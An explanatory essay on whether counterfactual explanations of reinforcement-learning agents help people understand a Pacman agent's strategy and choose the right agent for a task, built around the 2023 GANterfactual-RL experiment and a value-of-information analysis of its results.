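# Understanding an AI agent's strategy versus choosing the right agent for a task

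## What it means to understand an agent and to choose one

Explanations of an AI agent can help people understand its strategy without helping them choose the right agent for a task. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) reported this result from an experiment with agents that play the video game Pacman.

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions in pursuit of a result. A warehouse robot or a self-driving car makes thousands of decisions, each of which changes the situation in which it makes the next, whereas a program that labels a photograph makes only one. This makes agents hard to explain, and explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to their users, has mostly dealt with single decisions. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018) argued in *Agent Strategy Summarization* that users need an overview of an agent's behavior when they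 choose between interchangeable products such as Siri, Cortana and Alexa, work beside a surgical robot, or decide how much autonomy to grant an agent. Choosing between agents is probably the easiest of these to study, because a researcher can run every candidate and compare the results.

### Pacman as the running example

Much of the research uses Pacman, a game simple enough to illustrate the terms. The player steers Pacman through a maze full of pills while ghosts chase him, and he dies if one catches him. A normal pill is worth 10 points and a power pill 50. For a short time after Pacman eats a power pill, the ghosts turn blue and he can eat them. The first ghost is worth 200 points, the second 400, the third 800 and the fourth 1,600. Eating a power pill and then all four ghosts therefore earns 3,050 points, as much as 305 normal pills. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) used a version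 that gives a flat 200 points per ghost, so all four earn 800 points instead of 3,000.

Researchers usually model such a game as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states $S$ (every possible arrangement of Pacman, pills and ghosts), a set of actions $A$ (up, down, left, right), and probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. It also has a reward function $R(s,a)$, which assigns a number to taking action $a$ in state $s$. The agent's policy, $\pi$, is its rule for choosing an action in each state, $a = \pi(s)$.

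These agents learn their policies through reinforcement learning. The agent plays the game repeatedly, the reward function scores what happens, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total future reward. Many such agents use an estimate called a Q-value, written $Q(s,a)$, which is the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$.

A policy covers every state the agent could meet, which is far too many for a person to review. A person can, however, keep a strategy in mind. A strategy is the overall pattern in the agent's behaviour as someone would describe it after watching, such as "avoids ghosts" or "goes straight for the power pills". This description is much coarser than the policy, so "avoids ghosts" can describe two agents that would choose different directions at many junctions.

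Changing the reward function changes the strategy an agent learns. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a clear example with two agents in a small maze that has one ghost and one power pill. The HUNT agent wins by eating the ghost, which it can do only after eating the pill, and gets no reward for food. The EAT agent wins by clearing all the food and gets no reward for eating the ghost. HUNT therefore needs the pill, while EAT gains at most temporary safety from it, so the same position can call for opposite moves.

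The change can also be one of degree. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) split the score into normal pills, power pills, blue ghosts and dying, and told participants that different agents may weight these parts differently. Huber and colleagues trained three agents for their 2023 experiment. The first kept the game's default reward function, in which blue ghosts bring the most reward. The second received positive reward only for power pills, and the third received 1 point for every step in which no ghost killed it.

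None of these reward functions has to match what a user wants. A user who wants a high score and one who wants Pacman to stay alive as long as possible are choosing from the same agents for different tasks. Users also can't simply read an agent's strategy off its reward function, because the function specifies the agent's goals only indirectly. Huber and colleagues point out that the resulting strategy may not be what people would expect, even when it is optimal for the reward.

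### Explanations of an agent

*Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes global explanations, which describe the whole policy, from local explanations, which account for a particular decision. Strategy summaries are global, while saliency maps and counterfactual explanations are local.

A strategy summary is a short selection of situations that shows how an agent behaves overall. For Pacman, it might consist of five short clips of him near a ghost or a power pill, so the viewer doesn't have to watch long uneventful stretches. Amir and Amir compare their summaries to the highlight videos that sports scouts prepare, and their algorithm selects moments when the choice of action greatly affects the agent's expected reward.

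A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that influenced the agent's decision. If Pacman turns left and the map is brightest over a ghost on the right, the ghost strongly influenced that turn. *Explanation of Reinforcement Learning Model in Dynamic Multi-Agent System* (2020) describes a way to compute such a map one object at a time. The method paints over an object with the background colour, which gives an altered state $s_o$, and then calculates the change in the action's estimated value, $Q(s_o,a) - Q(s,a)$. Removing a pill should make the difference negative, because there is less left to gain, and removing a dangerous ghost should make it positive.

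A counterfactual explanation is a minimally changed situation in which the agent would have acted differently. Formally, given a state $s$ and another action $a'$, the task is to find a state $s'$ as close to $s$ as possible for which $\pi(s') = a'$. Huber and colleagues give the example of a Pacman agent that does not take the fastest path to a pill in the top right corner. A viewer cannot tell whether the agent was avoiding the ghost or failed to recognise the fastest path. In the counterfactual image, the ghost is gone and the agent takes the fastest path, which suggests that it was avoiding the ghost.

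Viewers have to infer different things from these explanations. A summary shows what the agent does in several situations, and the viewer has to guess what it responded to. A saliency map or a counterfactual gives evidence about what the agent responded to at one moment, and the viewer has to generalise from a handful of such moments to a strategy. A counterfactual also shows how an object would have to change for the agent to act differently, while a saliency map shows only that the object mattered.

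### What a study can measure

"Did the explanation work?" can mean at least four things, and they come with different ways of deciding who got it right.

In an understanding task, people describe an agent's strategy or say what it depends on. Septon and colleagues asked participants to briefly describe Pacman's strategy and to say which of two parts of the score, such as power pills or blue ghosts, an agent weighted more. Huber and colleagues had participants pick from a list the game objects that mattered most to the agent's strategy. The researchers can mark such answers because they set the reward function and know what each agent's training favoured.

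Predicting the agent's next action is a separate skill. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) set out to test whether people could use saliency maps to produce reasonable explanations of Pacman's behaviour and, as a separate aim, whether they could predict his next move. Researchers can check a prediction against the move the agent actually makes. A person may know that an agent avoids ghosts but not which of two safe corridors it will take. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) recommends prediction as a quick way to see what a user understands, provided that users also rate their confidence and justify their predictions. Without the justification, researchers can't tell understanding from a lucky guess.

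In the choice task, a person picks which of several agents should do a stated job. Amir and Amir asked participants to select a Pacman agent to play on their behalf. Huber and colleagues did the same with two goals, scoring more points and surviving longer, so an agent could be the right choice for one goal and the wrong choice for the other. The researchers determine the correct answer by having each agent play many games and averaging its results. The understanding task has a different correct answer, so a participant can get full marks on it by naming exactly what an agent's training favoured, without knowing how many points that behaviour earns.

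Finally, explanation satisfaction is the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. Hoffman and colleagues measure it by asking people how far they agree with statements about the explanation, such as that it is detailed enough or useful for their goals. They distinguish it from the "goodness" of an explanation, which independent researchers judge in advance using a checklist of qualities such as clarity and precision. Satisfaction ratings can't be scored as right or wrong, because a user who misunderstands the system can still accurately report feeling that they understand it.

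*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski et al., 2025) describes a coarser scheme with three levels: satisfaction, comprehension and team performance. Comprehension would include both describing a strategy and predicting an action. Choosing an agent is closest to team performance but is narrower, because the person makes one decision before the work starts and then leaves the agent to do it.

### From explanation to appropriate trust

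The model of Hoffman and colleagues is the most explicit statement of the expectation that a better description of a strategy leads to a better choice. They hypothesize that good and satisfying explanations let users build a good mental model, meaning an understanding of the AI system, and that this in turn lets them trust the system appropriately and perform well with it. In Pacman, for example, a counterfactual image would show that an agent avoids ghosts, and the viewer would then understand the agent better and know which tasks to give it.

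"Appropriate trust" has a fairly exact meaning here, and it comes from research on autopilots, factory controllers and other automation. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. Trust is appropriate when it matches what the system can really do, and they describe the match along several dimensions:

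- Calibration is the correspondence between a person's trust and the system's capabilities. Trust that exceeds them is overtrust and leads to misuse; trust that falls short is distrust and leads to disuse.
- Resolution is how finely trust separates different levels of capability. Someone who feels much the same about a Pacman agent that scores 500 points and one that scores 5,000 has poor resolution.
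- Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function of the system, or to a particular time or situation, instead of to the system in general.

When a user chooses an agent, it matters a good deal which task they trust it to do. A user may be right to trust an agent to keep Pacman alive but wrong to trust it to collect points, and Hoffman and colleagues expect such mixtures of trust and mistrust to be the norm in complex workplaces. An explanation should therefore raise trust only where the trust is justified, as *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) states. An explanation also succeeds when it leads a user to reject an agent that would have done the job badly.

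This is why studies of agents use the choice task to test trust. In 2021, Huber and colleagues had participants compare agents to learn whether they trusted the right one, and reflect on an agent's strategy to assess their mental models. Choice is a reasonable but imprecise measure of trust. Lee and See stress that trust guides reliance without completely determining it, and a participant who picks the wrong Pacman agent may have misjudged either the agent or the game.

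Lee and See also give a reason to expect that understanding an agent helps people choose one. They distinguish information about a system's performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how it operates) and its purpose (why its designers built it), and they hold that people draw inferences from one to another. Someone who understands the process, for instance, can estimate performance. An explanation of a Pacman agent's strategy is largely information about process, and choosing between agents requires judging their performance, so the hypothesis depends on that inference.

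Amir and colleagues expected strategy summaries to help people form mental models and choose between agents, but they also cited research showing that people's mental models of systems are incomplete and unstable, and that people have limited ability to "run" these models to predict what a system will do. A primary hypothesis of Hoffman and colleagues' model is that a measure of how well people perform with a system also measures how good their mental models are, but they wrote that this is "not to be taken for granted". They proposed checking it by comparing the mental models of the best and worst performers with each other and with an expert's.

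## A Pacman experiment in which understanding rose and choices did not improve

In their 2023 experiment, Huber and colleagues tested two steps that Hoffman and colleagues had proposed, that explanations improve people's understanding of an agent and that this understanding leads people to trust the right agent for a task. Counterfactual images had already helped people spot a defective agent, which is an easier problem.

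### An earlier success with a flawed agent

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), Olson, Khanna and colleagues tested whether counterfactual images could help people with no background in machine learning check an agent before its release. They used Space Invaders, a game in which the player slides a ship along the bottom of the screen and shoots at approaching aliens. One of their two agents saw the whole screen. The other could not see its own ship because the researchers had blanked out the region containing it. This agent still reached almost the same average score as the normal one, and people could not pick it out by watching the two play.

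Their method, called counterfactual state explanations (CSE), trains one network to compress a game image while removing whatever would reveal the agent's next action. A second network rebuilds the image from the compressed version and the agent's probabilities for each action. To make a counterfactual, the method shifts these probabilities towards a different action and rebuilds the image. Objects that don't influence the agent should stay unchanged. In all the counterfactuals for the flawed agent, the ship stayed where it was.

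Thirty people watched a video of each agent and said which one had a malfunction and which object it could not see. They then studied 20 explanations, looked at a chart that tallied their own judgements of what each agent paid attention to, and answered the same questions again. The number who identified the flawed agent rose from 17 to 27. None correctly named the flaw at first, but 18 did afterwards.

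Another 30 people went through the same steps with real game frames as counterfactuals. For each situation, the researchers searched 25 million recorded frames for the closest match in which the agent had acted differently. The best match often looked very different from the original, and the number of people who identified the flawed agent fell from 19 to 14. Both groups saw a tally chart, so the chart alone can't explain why the first group improved.

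This task resembles a choice between agents, but people could solve it without knowing how well either agent played. The two had almost equal scores, so identifying the flawed one did not show which would earn more points. Huber and colleagues point out that people only had to notice that one object never changed while others often did. To choose an agent for a job, a person also has to know how the agent responds to the objects it sees.

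### How the new method makes a counterfactual

Huber and colleagues, whose team included Olson, treated the problem as one of translating images from one group to another. They first sort game states by the action the agent takes in them, so that each action $a_i$ has its own group:

$$A_i = \{s \in S \mid \pi(s) = a_i\}$$

Frames in which Pacman goes left form one group, and frames in which he goes up form another. To show what would have made the agent go up instead of left, the method translates a "left" frame into an "up" frame, changing as little else as possible. Other researchers use the same kind of network to turn a picture of a horse into one of a zebra without changing the background.

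The network they chose, StarGAN, can translate between more than two groups. It has two parts that train against each other. The generator $G$ takes a frame $s$ and a target action $a'$ and produces an altered frame $G(s,a')$. The discriminator $D$ learns to tell real frames from generated ones, and also to predict which action the agent takes in a frame. Training adjusts the generator to reduce the sum of three penalties:

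$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \lambda_{cls}\,\mathcal{L}_{cls} + \lambda_{rec}\,\mathcal{L}_{rec}$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ is high when the discriminator can tell that the frame is not from the real game. It pushes the generator towards realistic images.
- $\mathcal{L}_{cls} = \mathbb{E}[-\log D_{cls}(a' \mid G(s,a'))]$ is high when the discriminator gives the target action a low probability in the new frame.
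- $\mathcal{L}_{rec} = \mathbb{E}[\lVert s - G(G(s,a'),a)\rVert_1]$ is high when translating the new frame back to the original action $a$ fails to restore the original frame. It discourages changes that have nothing to do with the action, and it carries ten times the weight of $\mathcal{L}_{cls}$.

The second penalty depends on the discriminator's prediction of what the agent would do, and no term in the sum checks the altered frame against the agent itself. Researchers can therefore use the method on any agent whose choices they can record, but the lack of a check is probably also one reason the method often fails.

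The researchers fed the counterfactuals back to the agent and measured how often they produced the target action, a share they call validity. They named the three Pacman agents blue-ghost, power-pill and fear-ghosts, the last of which was rewarded for staying alive. The new method's counterfactuals produced the target action in 59%, 49% and 46% of cases respectively, compared with 28%, 20% and 20% for CSE. An agent choosing at random among its five actions would pick the target 20% of the time, so CSE did no better than chance for the power-pill and fear-ghosts agents.

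The researchers sampled 400,000 training frames per agent, removed duplicates and evened out the number of frames per action. Without this preparation, validity for the blue-ghost agent fell from 59% to 45%. Only about 40,600 frames remained for the fear-ghosts agent after cleaning, and its counterfactuals were the least reliable of the three and altered the most pixels.

One example shows the difference in quality. The fear-ghosts agent is moving down, away from two ghosts, and the target action is to move up. CSE removes Pacman and the ghosts from the image. The new method moves Pacman to the other side of the maze, where he can safely go up. This image is better, but it still leaves some doubt about the agent's reasons, because it changes both Pacman's distance from the ghosts and his position in the maze.

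Later work has criticised both methods. *SAFE-RL* (2024), which introduced a rival method, says that they often generate implausible or meaningless images. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses a Pacman image that is unconvincing because Pacman does not appear in it. The survey found only five methods that explain an agent through counterfactual states.

### Design of the experiment

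Huber and colleagues recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and planned for 30 in each of three groups. Everyone saw five still images per agent, with the agent's action written above each. The control group saw only these images. The other two groups also had a slider under each image that gradually turned it into a counterfactual. One group's counterfactuals were made with CSE and the other's with the new method. The text above the image named the action the agent was supposed to take in the altered situation.

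The researchers let each agent play 50 games and used Amir and Amir's algorithm to select the five most important states. All three groups, including the control group, saw these states as a summary of the agent's strategy. The experiment could therefore measure what counterfactuals add to a summary, but not whether the summary itself helped people choose. Huber's dissertation, *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), treats this control group as equivalent to the summary-only groups in his two other Pacman studies.

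Before the tasks, participants read the rules of Pacman, played the game, and took a quiz on details such as when the ghosts turn blue. They could continue only after answering every question correctly. The groups with counterfactuals then took a second quiz on how to read them. The images showed only the maze, because showing the score and remaining lives would have made it easy to see which agent earned more.

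In the understanding task, participants chose up to two objects that they thought mattered most to an agent's strategy from a list of six: Pacman, normal pills, power pills, ghosts, blue ghosts and cherries. They earned a point if they chose the object that the agent's reward function favoured and no other object except Pacman. Choosing Pacman was allowed because every agent relies heavily on his position. With three agents, the maximum score was 3 points.

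In the choice task, participants saw the agents in pairs, with the same images and explanations as before and their own written descriptions of each agent. For each pair, they chose one agent to play on their behalf for points and one to play for survival. The researchers scored five of the six questions, leaving out the survival question for the blue-ghost and power-pill agents because those two survive for almost equally long. Participants received $5, plus 10 cents for each point in the understanding task and 5 cents for each point in the choice task.

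### Results

After exclusions, 81 people remained. The table gives the average for each group; the satisfaction ratings are those from just after the understanding task.

| Group | People | Understanding (out of 3) | Correct choices (out of 5) | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No counterfactuals | 30 | 0.80 | 3.23 | 3.77 |
| CSE | 28 | 1.18 | 3.21 | 3.20 |
| New method | 23 | 1.65 | 2.87 | 3.17 |

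People who saw the new counterfactuals scored about twice as high on understanding as the control group (p = 0.001). The effect size, a rank-biserial correlation, was r = 0.477, which means that in about 74% of random pairings of one person from each group, the person who saw the counterfactuals scored higher, counting ties as half. The new counterfactuals group also scored higher than the CSE group (p = 0.038).

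The understanding scores were still low. Picking one of the five objects other than Pacman at random would earn 0.6 points on average, which is within the control group's 95% confidence interval of 0.54 to 1.06. The control group may therefore have learned very little from the summaries about what each agent favoured. Even with the new counterfactuals, people gave the wrong answer for nearly half of the agents.

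Their choices did not improve. Someone flipping a coin would average 2.5 correct answers out of five. The control and CSE groups averaged about 3.2, and the new-method group, which understood the agents best, averaged 2.87, the lowest of the three. Its confidence interval, 2.47 to 3.27, just includes 2.5. No difference between groups was statistically significant (p = 0.536 for control vs. CSE, 0.852 for control vs. the new method, and 0.876 for CSE vs. the new method).

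### How firm the result on choices is

Huber and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which test for a difference in one predicted direction, so a p-value close to 1 means that the data went the other way. They had predicted that the new method would beat both alternatives and that the control group would beat CSE. The values of 0.852 and 0.876 therefore correspond to nominally worse choices under the new method, as the averages also show. This is weak evidence of harm, because two-tailed tests would give roughly 0.30 and 0.25, so differences of this size could easily arise by chance.

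The groups were also small. The researchers had planned for an effect of 0.7 standard deviations, which required 28 people per group, but the new-method group ended up with 23. With groups of 23 and 30, a one-tailed test has at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference only if that difference is about 0.69 standard deviations or more. If answers vary like coin flips, the standard deviation of a score out of five is $\sqrt{5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 1.12$. A difference of 0.69 standard deviations is then about 0.8 of a question, and the experiment could easily have missed a smaller gain.

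The new-method group scored on average 0.36 of a question below the control group, and the published confidence intervals imply an uncertainty of nearly 0.6 in either direction. The true effect of the new counterfactuals on choices could plausibly lie between 0.9 of a question worse and 0.2 better, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely. The result for CSE is less informative because it doesn't rule out a gain of half a question.

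Participants may also not have tried very hard, since an extra correct choice earned them only 5 cents, half as much as a point for understanding. The results come from a single game with three agents, although that is fairly typical of the field. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) describes counterfactual methods for such agents as still limited to simplified environments such as Gridworld, where an agent moves around a grid, and Atari games.

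### How much understanding improved

The claim that understanding rose also has weaknesses. Huber and colleagues excluded people who never looked at the counterfactuals during the understanding task, gave nonsensical written answers, or finished much faster than average. This removed seven people from the new-method group, two from the CSE group and none from the control group. Only the groups that had counterfactuals could lose people for ignoring them, so an equally inattentive person in the control group was more likely to be kept.

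This probably made the counterfactuals look better than they were, but it can't explain the whole gain. If all seven people excluded from the new-method group had scored zero, the group's average would still have been about 1.27, compared with 0.80 for the control group. The bias also strengthens the evidence that the counterfactuals didn't improve choices, because the new-method group did no better on the choice task even after losing some of its least attentive members.

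The evidence that CSE improved understanding is weaker. The researchers had predicted that CSE would mislead people, but they took its higher average as a sign that even poor counterfactuals help. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.09. The new method's advantage over CSE, at p = 0.038, would also not be significant if the 0.05 threshold were divided among the three comparisons. Only the new method's advantage over the control group is clear.

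I would put more weight on what the task required. A participant could score the point for the power-pill agent by picking power pills, without knowing whether the agent heads straight for them or waits until the ghosts are close. Huber and colleagues had argued that people need to learn both *which* objects influence an agent and *how* they do so, but the score covers only *which*. The participants' written descriptions did not count towards it.

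Even the correct answers rest on the assumption that the object an agent's reward function favours is the one that matters most to its strategy. Discussing a similar task from another of his studies, Huber acknowledges that nobody can yet obtain the ground truth about an agent's reasoning, and that an agent may not attend to its goal the way a person would.

The counterfactuals were often wrong as well. If the images in the experiment were typical of each method, the agent would not have taken the action named above the image in around half of the situations shown by the new method and more than 70% of those shown by CSE. People may still have recognised the important object by noticing what the images changed, but it is harder to work out from such images how the agent would behave.

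*ACTER* (2024) tested counterfactual explanations on a more demanding task. Participants saw car crashes in a highway driving task, with explanations of how different earlier actions would have changed the outcome, and had to diagnose and correct the failures. The counterfactuals did not help non-experts, probably because the task required reasoning about a long chain of states and actions, whereas earlier studies had shown one state at a time. Estimating how many points a Pacman agent will earn requires similar reasoning, so a counterfactual that helps people recognise an important object may not help them much with the estimate.

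### Lower satisfaction with counterfactuals

People were more satisfied without counterfactuals. After the understanding task, the control group gave an average rating of 3.77 and the CSE group 3.20 (p = 0.004). The gap was similar after the choice task (3.75 and 3.14, p = 0.008).

Huber and colleagues used a one-tailed test for an increase in satisfaction, so they report only that people given the new method were not more satisfied than the control group. The p-value after the understanding task was 0.996, so a test for a decrease would have given about 0.004, the same as for CSE. The group that understood the agents best was thus about as dissatisfied as the CSE group. A developer who relied only on the satisfaction ratings would have dropped the explanations that most helped people understand the agents.

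The researchers suggest that the counterfactuals took extra mental effort to interpret. Participants who saw them had more to take in, but all three groups spent similar amounts of time on the main tasks. Visual flaws are another likely cause. Participants in both counterfactual groups complained about them, and one wrote that the images "would have worked better if there were fewer or no artifacts".

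Counterfactuals can be popular with users, however. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a method that generates an earlier situation from which the agent would have acted as the user wanted. The method helped people find what in the environment had caused an agent to fail, raised their satisfaction and trust, and reduced their mental effort.

### Lack of expertise as an explanation

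Huber and colleagues argue that participants' choices did not improve because the participants lacked expertise in the game. In their view, a person who has identified two agents' strategies still has to judge which one suits the goal, and people often assume that an agent that survives longer will also collect more points.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it. Every participant had passed the quiz on the rules, so any missing knowledge must have concerned how different ways of playing turn out. The researchers asked when participants had last played Pacman and used the answers to check that the groups were similar, but they did not report whether recent players chose better. Huber repeats the explanation in his dissertation without testing it.

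The experiment also compared only group averages. It would have been useful to know whether the people who scored highest on understanding made better choices than others in the same group. If they did, understanding does help, and the counterfactuals didn't produce enough of it. If they didn't, there would be a stronger case that people also needed something else, such as expertise.

People may not have understood the agents well enough to choose between them. Comparing two agents requires understanding both. People in the new-method group identified the right object for 55% of the agents. If their answers for different agents were independent, they were right about both agents in a pair only about 30% of the time. Some may have chosen poorly because they were wrong about one of the agents, even if they knew the game well.

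The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Huber and colleagues list the failure to calibrate trust as a deficiency of counterfactual explanations and call for better ones. Better images might well help people who have misread an agent's strategy. They would do little for someone who already knows that one agent chases blue ghosts and another avoids ghosts, but does not know which will score more.

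## From a strategy to its results: the step that understanding leaves out

To choose between an agent that chases blue ghosts and one that avoids ghosts, a person has to work out how well each strategy scores. An explanation of the strategies helps little with this. Someone with a mistaken idea of the game can even make a worse choice after learning both strategies correctly.

### What a chooser has to work out

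Suppose the user's goal is a number that adds up over the game, such as points earned or steps survived. Write $g(s,a)$ for the amount that action $a$ in state $s$ adds to it. An agent's value for that goal is the total it collects on average:

$$V_g(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} g(s_t, a_t)\right], \qquad a_t = \pi(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $T$ is the last step of the game and $P$ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. A Q-value is a similar sum, but it counts the training reward rather than the user's goal.

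The value depends on the policy $\pi$, the goal $g$ and how the environment responds, $P$. In Pacman, $P$ covers where the ghosts go, how often they catch him and how many he can reach while they are blue. An explanation of strategy describes only the policy. "Goes straight for the power pills" describes an agent's moves, but not whether a power pill usually leads to four eaten ghosts, worth 3,000 points, or to none.

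Participants in the 2023 experiment knew the goal and the rules, but the rules cover only what happens at a single step. A person can know that ghosts are deadly and that the fourth blue ghost is worth 1,600 points without knowing how often an aggressive agent survives long enough to eat one. Still images could not provide that information. Video clips would have shown a little of how the game responds, but five short clips are a small sample.

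A chooser only needs to know which of two agents would do better, so rough knowledge can be enough when the agents differ widely. A chooser who knows the reward functions can also match them to the goal without estimating anything. The blue-ghost agent was trained on the game's own scoring, so it is probably a good choice for points, and the fear-ghosts agent was trained to stay alive, so it is probably a good choice for survival. This method would have settled every scored question except one of the five, which compared the power-pill and fear-ghosts agents on points. However, participants did not see the reward functions. They saw evidence of which objects mattered to an agent, and knowing that blue ghosts matter most to an agent does not establish that it was trained to maximise the score.

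### Longer survival and fewer points

Huber and colleagues report the following averages for the three agents. The last column divides the average score by the average number of steps.

| Agent | Average points | Average steps survived | Points per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-ghost | 2,035.6 | 708 | 2.9 |
| Power-pill | 1,488 | 696 | 2.1 |
| Fear-ghosts | 944.4 | 6,490 | 0.15 |

The fear-ghosts agent survives about nine times as long as the blue-ghost agent but earns less than half as many points, because the blue-ghost agent earns about 20 times as much per step.

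According to Huber and colleagues, many people assume that longer survival brings more points. This is reasonable for any one agent. Pacman can't score after he dies, so the blue-ghost agent would earn more if it lived longer and kept playing the same way. The assumption fails when people use it to compare agents that play differently, because an aggressive agent can take much better advantage of the high rewards for blue ghosts.

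Consider someone who identifies all three strategies correctly but holds this belief. The table works through the five scored questions.

| Question | Better agent | Choice under the survival belief | Expected marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points: blue-ghost or fear-ghosts? | Blue-ghost | Fear-ghosts | 0 |
| Points: power-pill or fear-ghosts? | Power-pill | Fear-ghosts | 0 |
| Points: blue-ghost or power-pill? | Blue-ghost | A guess | 0.5 |
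| Survival: blue-ghost or fear-ghosts? | Fear-ghosts | Fear-ghosts | 1 |
| Survival: power-pill or fear-ghosts? | Fear-ghosts | Fear-ghosts | 1 |

The total is 2.5 out of five, the same as a person would average by guessing every answer, so perfect understanding of the agents added nothing to the score. A person with the same understanding and a correct idea of the game would have scored all five marks.

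The loss is larger when measured in game points. Someone who flips a coin to choose between the blue-ghost and fear-ghosts agents gets 1,490 points on average. Someone who knows both strategies but holds the survival belief gets 944.4, while someone who knows both strategies and how the game rewards them gets 2,035.6.

These figures illustrate how the gap could arise. They don't measure what the participants believed, and the new-method group's average of 2.87 could have come about in other ways. An easy check would be to score the survival questions and the points questions separately. People with the survival belief should do well on the survival questions and badly on the points questions, while people who are guessing should do equally poorly on both. Huber and colleagues report only the total out of five, which isn't enough to tell the two apart.

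### When good information makes a choice worse

Decision theorists measure the worth of a piece of information by how much it improves a decision. If $U$ is the result, $a$ the choice and $v$ the signal a person receives, then

$$\text{value of information} = \mathbb{E}_v\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}(U \mid a, v)\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}(U \mid a)$$

The value of a signal is the average result a decision-maker gets from the best choice given the signal, minus the average result of the best choice without it. As *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) explains, this value is never negative, because the decision-maker can always ignore the signal.

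Take a person who faces two unlabelled agents, one blue-ghost and one fear-ghosts, and wants points. Without a signal, either choice is worth 1,490 points on average. Now suppose an explanation lets the person tell which is which with probability $q$, where $q$ is at least one half. Someone who knows the game picks the agent that looks like blue-ghost, and the explanation is worth

$$2035.6\,q + 944.4\,(1-q) - 1490 = 1091.2\,(q - 0.5)$$

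That comes to about 273 points if the person is right 75% of the time and about 546 if they are always right.

The formula assumes that the person picks the option that really is best given the signal. Someone with a false belief picks the option that looks best under that belief, $\hat a(v)$, and the game then pays out according to the facts. The worth of the signal to that person is

$$\mathbb{E}_v\left[\mathbb{E}(U \mid \hat a(v), v)\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}(U \mid a)$$

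and this can be negative. The person with the survival belief picks whichever agent looks like fear-ghosts, so the same explanation costs about 273 points at 75% accuracy and 546 at 100%. While the two agents were indistinguishable the belief did no harm, because there was no way to act on it. Ignoring the explanation would have avoided the loss, but the person has no reason to ignore it, since by their own lights it has just improved their choice.

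A group average can hide these effects. If half of a group knows how the game awards points and the other half holds the survival belief, a better explanation raises one half's points by as much as it lowers the other's, so the average stays the same however good the explanation is.

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) use the value of information to evaluate explanations. They first calculate how much a perfect reasoner could gain on the task from all the available information, and then how much of that gain people miss when they decide unaided. Finally, they measure how much the explanation changes people's results. This change, which they call the behavioral value, can be negative.

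Their first two checks, applied to the Pacman experiment, suggest that choosers had plenty of room to improve. A chooser who knew the agents and the game perfectly would get all five questions right, well above the control group's average. The behavioral value of the new counterfactuals was slightly negative, though not reliably so.

They also prove that an explanation computed from the model's inputs and prediction adds nothing for a perfect reasoner who already has both, because that reasoner could have worked it out unaided. Anyone who offers such an explanation is therefore assuming that people can't extract all the information for themselves. The Pacman case is a bit different, because participants saw only five states per agent and a counterfactual could give them new facts about the policy. But the perfect reasoner in the proof also knows exactly how signals relate to results, which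 a Pacman novice doesn't.

Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of imperfect reasoner whom explanations might help. One works from a blurred version of the facts, and the other has correct beliefs but fails to pick the best action. The person with the survival belief reads the signal clearly and chooses consistently but uses a wrong model of the game, and so fits neither kind. A clearer explanation of the agent does not correct that model.

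A reanalysis of two earlier experiments shows why it matters how much room people have to improve. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They did poorly on their own, and highlighting the words that influenced an AI's prediction raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. Even random highlighting raised it by 7 points, so some of the gain probably had little to do with understanding the model. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost no useful information that people's own judgements had missed, and their effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1.

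People also leave a lot of available information unused. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) studied a task that people did first alone and then with an AI's predictions. The predictions contained about 65% of the total possible information value, and people's unaided decisions contained about 15%. When people could see the predictions, their decisions reached only 30%, less than half of what they would have reached by copying the AI.

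### Why explanations need knowledge of the task

In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations of a model can't supply the missing knowledge by themselves. They study classification, in which a model labels each case, such as marking a hotel review "genuine" or "deceptive". A person might understand which label is correct, which label the model will give, or whether the model is wrong. Every quantitative test of understanding in the 32 papers they reviewed measured at least one of these.

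Explanation methods produce a saliency map or a counterfactual from the model, with no separate access to the truth. The paper's first theorem is that such an explanation can therefore help a person guess what the model will output. The second theorem applies when the person already sees the model's prediction. Given the case and the model, the explanation is statistically independent of the correct label, so it can't help anyone find that label or notice an error unless they bring some knowledge of the task. The proof assumes that the prediction is already the best answer the model can give, which rules out an explanation that contains a better one.

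Their example is an alien who sorts news articles by topic and knows no human language. From a highlighted "basketball", the alien can learn that the model links this string of symbols to the sports category, but not whether the link is right. A developer who reads English can judge that, which is why the same highlighting is useful for finding faults in a model.

For agents, the policy corresponds to the model's label, and how far the agent falls short of the user's goal corresponds to the model's errors. The theorems don't carry over directly because they concern single cases with a right answer, and the researchers say that tasks other than classification need substantial further work. But the reasoning about sources of information does apply to the Pacman images, because the generator learned from recorded frames and the actions an agent chose in them, without any information about the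 scores that followed.

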